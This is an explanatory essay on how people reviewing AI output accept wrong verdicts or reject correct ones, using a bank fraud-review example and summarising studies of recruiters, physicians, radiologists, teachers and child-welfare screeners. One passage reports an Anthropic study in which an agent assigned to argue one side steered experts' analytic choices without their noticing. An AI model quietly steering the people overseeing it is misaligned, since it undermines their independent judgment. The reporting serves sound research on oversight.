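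One kind of target can also be rare even when targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The bank has the same problem in band B, the payments it sends to its analysts. Three in ten verdicts in that band are wrong, so analysts find plenty of errors. But if most of those errors involve stolen phones, an analyst may still overlook the occasional false invoice.

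These experiments used pictures, so the percentages may not carry over to reading payment files. But reviewers of payment files probably also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A catch rate measured in band B, where errors are common, is therefore likely to be higher than the catch rate in band A, where one verdict in a hundred is wrong.

A more accurate AI system can let fewer errors through even when reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose Wolfe's percentages applied to 1,000 reviewed verdicts. If half the verdicts were wrong, reviewers would miss 7% of the 500 errors, or 35. If 1% were wrong, they would miss 30% of the 10 errors, or three.

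### Better AI and less effort

Checking an AI system also brings less reward when the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's assessment of a candidate or examine the application more closely. A correct decision is worth 1. Closer examination always reveals the truth, but it takes effort that subtracts C from that value. The recruiter therefore looks closer only if the probability of being wrong otherwise is greater than C. If C is 0.05, the recruiter accepts any verdict at least 95% likely to be right.

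This is the bank's escalation threshold with C in place of R/E, except that the reviewer now applies it privately. As a result, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they examine every application, or with a perfect AI, whose verdicts are always right, so they examine none. In between, they sometimes accept a wrong verdict. The model exaggerates this effect by assuming that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua expects that if effort sometimes failed, accuracy would still dip as the AI improved, but would end up higher than it started.

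To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters received no recommendations. Others received recommendations that were 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect, with instructions that gave the approximate accuracy. Recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without it. They earned their usual hourly rate plus up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

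The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| Recommendations | Recruiter followed them | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) overstates the evidence that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one when it calls the result clear and striking. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on a ten-point score that also counts how confident they were, and that result is on the border of statistical significance.

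The difference in time is much more reliable. Recruiters spent about ten seconds longer on each application with the worse AI than with the better one, but those with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The worse AI seems to have made people work longer, perhaps because they had to settle more disagreements with it. The number of clicks, which measured how much of each application they opened, did not differ reliably.

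"Asleep" is also an odd word for recruiters who rejected 26% of the recommendations from an AI that was wrong 15% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that they would have been right in 85% of cases if they had always followed the AI, compared with 74% when they used their own judgment. Even recruiters whose AI was always right rejected 15% of its recommendations. Relying too little on the AI did at least as much damage here as lack of effort.

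Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. They said the company was "very pleased" with the better AI's candidates but only "pleased" with the worse one's, which could have changed how hard people worked. The experiment is fair evidence that people spend more time when they expect an AI to be wrong more often, but it gives little reason to give reviewers a worse AI.

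### Attention, experts and training

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed both literatures. The review explains the two problems as overlapping effects of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and people give the automated one less attention than it needs. In automation bias, people give too little attention to information that would show the machine's advice is wrong.

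The review found both problems among experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Summarizing the review, Jovchevski and colleagues note that automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. It is also stronger when the machine doesn't indicate its confidence in each case.

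In a second experiment in Skitka's report, some obvious remedies achieved little. Using the same kind of fallible aid, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

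Neither the second person nor the on-screen reminder made a measurable difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could verify. The group that had to verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably better. Explaining the problem removed about a third of the errors of commission but had no effect on omissions. Unlike a wrong instruction, a missing warning gives a person no occasion to check.

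Attention was divided in the pairs too, because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Two reviewers with nothing else to do might perform better, but many organisations that assign a second reviewer also give that person other work.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, the reviewer never looks at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the reviewer sees that evidence but follows the machine anyway, as if it had more authority, and so gives up the judgment that the job requires.

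An analyst shows the weak form by approving the roofing payment without opening the payee's details, because the changed account number was available in the records. An analyst shows the strong form by seeing the new number, finding it suspicious, and still approving the payment because the system classified it as legitimate. Displaying the number prominently might help the first analyst, but the second has already seen it and needs a reason to trust their own judgment or a rule that requires a phone call.

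Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a military case that resembles the strong form. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

It is often hard to tell which form an error took. In Skitka's experiments the gauges were on the same screen as the aid's instructions, so a student who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and discounted it. A bank can record which files an analyst opens. This record is good evidence that the analyst did not consult an unopened file, but it doesn't prove that the analyst took in the contents of an opened one.

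Following the machine despite contrary evidence isn't always a mistake, either. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were never wrong, so they had no good reason to prefer the aid. The bank's analysts have no such gauge, and many honest firms change their account numbers. If the system has already factored in the change and is still 99% likely to be right, the analyst should usually accept its verdict. Strong automation bias occurs only when the evidence should have changed the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that the term does not fit errors caused by an unreasonable workload, which are the fault of whoever set the workload.

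### When skimming is rational

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to much of the research on complacency because missing a failure doesn't prove that a person was complacent. Someone who supervises several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so the best strategy is to look often at those that change or fail often and seldom at the reliable ones. Even a person who follows this strategy perfectly will miss a failure that happens between two looks. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often.

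The objection is persuasive for several of these experiments. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave their participants two other tasks, and paying less attention to a dependable routine may have been a sensible way to do all three. This defence is weaker for participants whose routine consistently missed many malfunctions. Alberdi (2009) makes the related point that errors with computer aids may come from a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty, though "complacency" often seems the natural explanation. How a person uses the computer's help depends on the particular case, their own skill and the computer's design, so the same person may rely on it too much in one case and too little in the next.

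In band A of the bank's payments, even approving everything unread can be justified. A perfect check would prevent an average loss of 1 euro per payment and cost 5 euros, so checking all 600 payments would cost 3,000 euros a day to prevent at most 600 euros of losses. If the bank told its analysts to review band A and they approved everything unread instead, they would save it at least 2,400 euros a day, provided they spent the time on other useful work.

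A very quick check could still be worthwhile. At 5 euros for four minutes, 1 euro buys 48 seconds of an analyst's time. A 30-second check that caught every error would pay for itself, but one that caught only half would have to take less than 24 seconds. So if the analysts check band A at all, skimming is about right.

The same behaviour would be complacent in band B. An error-free check there saves 30 euros on average and costs 5, so an analyst who approves these payments after a glance wastes most of the value of the review. A manager who saw only that the analyst approved each payment in ten seconds would need to know the system's error rate and the cost of an error to tell whether the analyst was being sensible or complacent.

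### When the defence fails

Skimming band A is reasonable only while the system's error rate stays low. If a new kind of fraud raised the rate from 1% to 10%, an error-free check would save 10 euros and cost 5, and skimming would cost the bank 3,000 euros a day more than checking. The analysts would struggle to notice the change because they had stopped reading the files, and months of steady performance would have given them little reason to expect it. Someone else has to watch the error rate, for instance by auditing a random sample.

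An average can also hide a cluster of errors. Suppose ten of the 600 payments go to firms whose account numbers have just changed, and the system is wrong about five of those and only one of the other 590. The error rate in band A is still 1%. Checking the ten would cost 50 euros and save up to 500, while checking the rest would cost 2,950 euros and save at most 100. Skimming is therefore reasonable for most of the band, but an analyst who skims all 600 payments equally will check these ten too lightly. To check them properly, someone must first identify the group.

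The argument also assumes that the person who decides how much to check bears the consequences of the errors. In Dell'Acqua's model, reviewers weigh effort against how much an error would hurt them personally. Suppose an analyst finds a check as unpleasant as losing 1 euro, and a missed fraud means a reprimand as unpleasant as losing 3 euros. A rational analyst then checks only when the chance of an error is above one in three. In band B the chance is 30%, so the analyst skims there too, although each missed fraud costs somebody 100 euros.

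Personal stakes can also make reviewers check too much. An analyst who expects heavy blame for a missed fraud and none for a delayed payment will block too many legitimate transfers. The bank's own stakes can distort checking too. If customers bear the losses from false invoices, the bank may find it cheapest to let its analysts skim cases, and the losses won't appear in its own figures.

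## How often reviewers accept wrong AI output or reject correct output

A bank whose analysts review AI verdicts needs to measure both how many wrong verdicts they accept and how many correct ones they overturn. An analyst who approves everything never overturns a correct verdict but catches no errors, while one who reverses everything does the opposite. Many experiments measure only one of these rates, which is partly why some researchers conclude that people trust AI too much and others that they trust it too little.

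### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They could use or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also consult their usual references. For 22 of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

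Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the planted errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for the overall score and 18 for the first-choice diagnosis, both too large to attribute to chance.

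The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the error group were correct. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where that group received correct recommendations, physicians who received wrong recommendations chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time, almost 30 percentage points below colleagues who received correct ones.

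The trial was small, and because all the physicians had access to the AI, it can't show whether they would have done better without the AI. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong half the time, but its frequent errors also gave the physicians more chances to become suspicious than a better system would have.

An earlier experiment produced much larger losses. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

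| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

When the AI suggested a wrong rating, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Nobody rated the images without suggestions, so some of these errors may have occurred because the images were difficult to rate.

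Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the usual reading of the physician trial. They argue that the result need not be automation bias, because wrong advice from any source misleads people. A doctor who hears a confident wrong diagnosis from a colleague may also stop looking for the right one.

The disagreement is partly about the definition of automation bias. Many of the physicians probably showed it if the term means following a machine's output despite available evidence against it, because the written cases contained evidence for the right diagnosis. A narrower definition is deferring to advice because a machine gave it. The trial can't show that, since no physician received the same wrong diagnoses from a colleague. The difference matters to a hospital considering replacing its AI system with a second doctor's opinion. That would help with the narrower kind of bias but would do little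 if a wrong suggestion has much the same effect whatever its source.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague and from an AI

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher graded a piece of student work in their own subject. The work came with a suggested score of five out of ten, which was always wrong, and a checklist of which parts of the answer were right. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had.

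Some teachers graded work that deserved an eight, so the suggested five was too harsh. Others graded work that deserved a two, so the five was too lenient. When the suggestion was too harsh, the gap between the teachers' final grades and the correct grade was 22% larger with the AI label than with the colleague label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

This answers the objection only in part for harsh errors, and not at all for lenient ones. The teachers saw identical work and identical scores, so the extra 22% for harsh errors must come from the label, which means people do defer more to a machine in those cases. But teachers also missed the correct grade when the score came from a colleague. If they missed it by 1 point on average with the colleague label, they would have missed it by 1.22 points with the AI label, and the label would account for 0.22 of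 those points, or 18%. The other 82% would have occurred anyway, either because any wrong suggestion influences people or because teachers don't always grade according to the checklist.

The result also may not carry over to diagnosis, because a language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, whereas a score alone gives a teacher no reasoning to dispute. To test this directly, researchers could show physicians the same wrong diagnoses, with the same reasons, under both labels.

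Teachers who saw the harsh AI score tended to credit the system with ability and responsibility, and the researchers estimate that these impressions account for more than half of the label's effect. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation that people read strictness as competence. That is plausible, but the researchers did not assign the impressions at random, so teachers may have credited the system with competence because they had already accepted its harsh score.

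The teachers' general opinions of AI did not reliably predict how they treated its scores. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), they rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading. The teachers who deferred most to harsh AI scores were younger, had postgraduate degrees or said they were confident with technology. An organisation that chose reviewers for their technical confidence, or for their stated distrust of AI, could easily end up with reviewers who accept its mistakes.

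Each teacher graded one piece of work, with a checklist that made the correct grade fairly easy to find. Real grading is less clear-cut and more hurried, which could make teachers rely more on the AI's score or think harder. Still, the difference between harsh and lenient errors matters when testing reviewers. If the bank's analysts behave like these teachers, they may be slower to overturn a wrong verdict of "fraud" from an AI than from a colleague. A test that used only wrong verdicts of "legitimate" would not reveal this.

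### When the AI's view comes first

Reviewers often learn more about a case or a system after seeing the AI's answer, which in principle gives them an opportunity to discover that the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would use that opportunity.

In two online experiments, 105 and 118 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's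 effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

| | Patients who received the drug | Physicians' rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
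| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and so could expect six or seven fewer recoveries than if they had treated all 30.

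The label also affected what the physicians could learn. To judge whether a drug works, you have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The average physician in the first experiment left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, far too few for a comparison. Their rating for the other group, where they had about 13 untreated patients, was almost exactly right. But a lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered, yet still rated the useless drug at 47.

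The physicians reasonably followed the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients and no reason to suspect the AI, but they adjusted too little afterwards. The experiments can't show that they would have adjusted more if a panel of doctors had supplied the labels, so the objection to the diagnosis trial applies here too. People also tend to see an effect where none exists when most patients recover anyway, whether or not an AI is involved. Unlike the physicians in the experiments, practising doctors usually know a patient's history and may know whether anyone has validated the system. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to clinical work.

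*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, looked at an earlier stage, when experts make choices while working with an AI agent. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In the study, 50 practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for working out what causes what) used Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme improved farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it.

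The analysis involved four choices, such as which statistical method to use, each with two defensible options. For every participant, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option and had instructions to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, but this overstates its effect, because they would have done so 50% of the time if it had no influence. A better measure is how much more often they chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that when a participant had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the participant switched in 60% of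 cases. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer formed an independent judgment.

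Neither option was wrong, so the study did not test whether people catch errors. Someone with no strong view loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, also reports that serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without AI, but only 6% of those done with the agent. If that comparison is sound, the agent steered people's choices but also prevented many mistakes.

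The order of events probably explains much of the result. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or proposal to influence later judgments, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Anchoring also occurs without machines, so this too is compatible with the view that people would follow early advice from anyone.

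The agent was told to advocate one side, which an ordinary assistant would not be, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. But ordinary agents also favour some choices over others. In a separate test without assigned sides, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many organisations use the same model, their reviewers may agree with each other only because they all received the same suggestion.

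### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The opposite fault appears in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. They saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probability of each finding, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For every finding, they gave a probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

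The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The researchers checked the AI and the participants against the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, who had seen each image and the clinical history. Some participants read the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would not remember the AI's earlier estimates. This let the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without the AI.

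The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, even though they moved their stated probabilities towards the AI's. The estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were already confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

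Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. The model uses odds, in which a probability of 75% is 3 to 1. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The AI's evidence has a strength of 3 if an estimate like the one it gave is three times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. An ideal reader gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own view (d = 1). If b is smaller than d, the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. An ideal reader also counts only the AI evidence that their own reading does not already contain.

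That last condition matters because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, and the AI's estimate has a strength of 3. If the AI found something the radiologist had missed, the odds should rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If it only detected the same shadow, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it half weight arrives at about 5.2 to 1 in both cases.

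| What the AI's estimate is based on | Correct probability | Radiologist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist missed | 90% | 84% |
| The same shadow the radiologist saw | 75% | 84% |

The same habit makes the radiologist trust the AI too little in the first situation and too much in the second. The half weight is only an illustration, but the radiologists' behaviour best fitted the combination of giving the AI too little weight and treating its estimates as independent of their own reading. In the model, giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit, but treating overlapping evidence as independent can make a reader perform worse with the AI than without it.

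On these results, the best arrangement gives most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI help if the radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists' result isn't a general rule, because in the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's estimates helped when they had to decide every case.

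The benchmark in this experiment is an expert consensus, which can be wrong. The AI is an academic system from 2019, and participants saw only its probability estimates, with no marks on the image. The Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists saw both scores and marks, shows that detection can be better with AI support.

The radiologists' result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. If people are less accurate than the AI, many of their changes will replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The experiments date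 from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. Unless people have learned to rely on it more, these losses have probably become more common.

### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that people would have done better by following an AI more often, yet they followed it enough for its discrimination to affect their decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier session. Personnel staff earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had added up numbers in that session,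 and bankers according to whether a chosen applicant had repaid a loan.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally reluctant to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always doing what the AI recommended.

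This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, since German and Italian professionals each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

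Gaudeul and colleagues report algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, and no automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, instead warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The results support both statements. The professionals had an override rate of almost one half, but they did not direct their overrides at the discriminatory recommendations. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They seem to have simply added the AI's grade to what they already thought.

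Whether the professionals who followed the generic AI made an error depends on the standard used to judge them. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance somewhat better than the fair one, and the professionals' pay depended on performance. The incentives therefore rewarded following it, even though the outcome was discriminatory. Reviewers can't be expected to stop discrimination if their organisation rewards only accuracy. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

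### Child-welfare screeners who noticed wrong scores

In some workplaces, people can choose well which AI outputs to override. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls reporting suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 a computer model has given them a risk score for each report, based on the county's records about the people involved. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) discovered that a technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some of these scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done.

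The screeners used the scores, since their decisions changed after the county introduced the model. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even for high scores, where the rules called for an investigation and a screener who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

The screeners had advantages over most participants in the experiments. They heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and they could look up much of the same history in the county's records. A score that was too low because of missing data would have conflicted with what they could see. They also did this job every day, with real children at risk. Nobody had planted errors or told them to look for any, so the result can't be an effect of taking part in a test.

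The researchers defined a wrong score as one that differed from the model's correct calculation, so they tested whether screeners notice a malfunction, not whether they notice mistakes the model makes when it works as intended. Screeners may be much worse at noticing those mistakes, because the model and the records they read could mislead them in the same direction. The study also compares decisions on different reports, so other differences between the reports might explain part of the result. It is still good evidence that experienced staff with their own information can catch some errors without being told to expect them.

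### How people can trust AI too much and too little

The same reviewers can show both over-trust, by accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance, by rejecting correct output. In band B, the bank's 250 doubtful payments a day, the AI is wrong about 75 and right about 175. If analysts accept 60% of the wrong verdicts and overturn 10% of the correct ones, they correct 30 errors and create 17.5 new ones, for a net gain of 12.5 correct decisions. At 100 euros per error, that saves 1,250 euros, exactly what the 250 reviews cost, so the two faults together leave the review with no net benefit.

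A single habit can also produce both errors, as in the example of the radiologist and the shadow. A reviewer who adjusts their answer part of the way towards the AI's, without being able to tell when the AI is right, will adjust too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right.

A study's design affects whether it finds over-reliance or under-reliance. In the grading experiment every suggested score was wrong, so teachers could accept wrong scores but had no correct ones to reject. In the physician trial, half of one group's recommendations contained planted errors, while the comparison group received only correct advice. That comparison measures the harm from wrong advice but not how often physicians rejected good advice. Agarwal and colleagues compared people with and without a system that was usually better than they were, which makes under-reliance much easier to see. An organisation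 that tests its reviewers only with planted errors will likewise measure how often they accept wrong output but not how often they reject correct output.

People seem most likely to accept wrong output when they see it before forming their own view and when it comes with arguments they can adopt. Both conditions were present in Anthropic's study of analysts. In the mammography experiment, more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. But the physicians in the drug experiments were also professionals, and a professional qualification does little to help someone who knows only what the AI has supplied about the case.

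People are more likely to reject correct output when they are already confident in their own view and the AI is more accurate than they are. The radiologists had usually read the image themselves, and the Commission's professionals had preferences about applicants before they saw any grades. Neither group learned during the task which of their decisions had been right, so they could not tell that the AI was doing better.

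Having views of their own helped make the child-welfare screeners effective, but it can also lead reviewers to under-rely on AI. The screeners differed in that their views rested on relevant information the model lacked or had processed wrongly. Before relying on reviewers to catch errors, an organisation should therefore ask what information they can have about a case that the AI lacks, and whether it is relevant to the errors the AI makes.

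General advice to trust the AI less is unlikely to help much, because it leads reviewers to overturn more correct verdicts as well as more wrong ones. If the bank's analysts became more sceptical and overturned 50% of the wrong verdicts in band B but also 20% of the correct ones, they would correct 37.5 errors and create 35. The reviews would save the bank only 250 euros a day and still cost it 1,250.

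## Designing what the reviewer sees and in what order

Design choices can adjust a reviewer's trust in an AI more selectively than general advice to trust it less. A designer can decide when the verdict appears, which explanations and warnings come with it, which records the reviewer sees, and how much of a task each review covers.

### Judging the case first

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. At the bank, an analyst would mark a payment as legitimate or fraudulent, then see the system's verdict and have the chance to change the answer. Since the analyst has to look at the records to answer, this should prevent the weak form of automation bias, in which the reviewer never sees the contrary evidence. The AI's verdict also can't anchor the analyst's first view.

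The best-known early evidence for delaying an AI's suggestion is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described in Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. In the experiment, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in food with help from an AI. Some answered first and could then update their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only on request. Others saw it immediately, with an explanation or a statement of how uncertain the AI was. When the AI was wrong, people in the first three groups followed it less often than people who saw its suggestion immediately. When it was right, the two approaches worked about equally well.

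Only the update condition required people to judge first, and the reported result combines all three forcing conditions. Participants trusted and liked these versions less because they took more effort. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, so the method may least help reviewers who already tend to skim.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing with an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the AI and two visual displays of the sound. The instructions gave the AI's validation accuracy as 96%.

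The AI was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with displays from a different recording, as a further sign that the system was broken. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

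Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong, so they caught 58% of the AI's errors there. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than people who had not yet seen its answer. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

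In the last block, the final answers of participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first, a difference of little more than one recording per person. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the standard error of that gap is about seven percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

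Participants who judged first gave first answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. They made the additional errors when they abandoned correct first answers after the AI disagreed. This resembles the strong form of automation bias, which cognitive forcing does little to prevent because the reviewer has already examined the evidence. Their confidence in their first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, while participants' trust in the AI had clearly fallen only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

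Given what the participants knew, this was not unreasonable. A physician who is right 80% of the time should usually give way to an AI that is right 96% of the time. The number of disagreements should have made them suspicious, though. With two possible answers, the physician and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are unrelated, this happens in

0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96 = 22% of cases.

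A physician should expect to disagree with the AI on about two recordings in ten, but would have disagreed on eight in the last block, where the AI was always wrong. Reviewers may not keep count, but software can if they record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. This form of cognitive forcing could therefore help an organisation detect a failing system even if it doesn't help the individual reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

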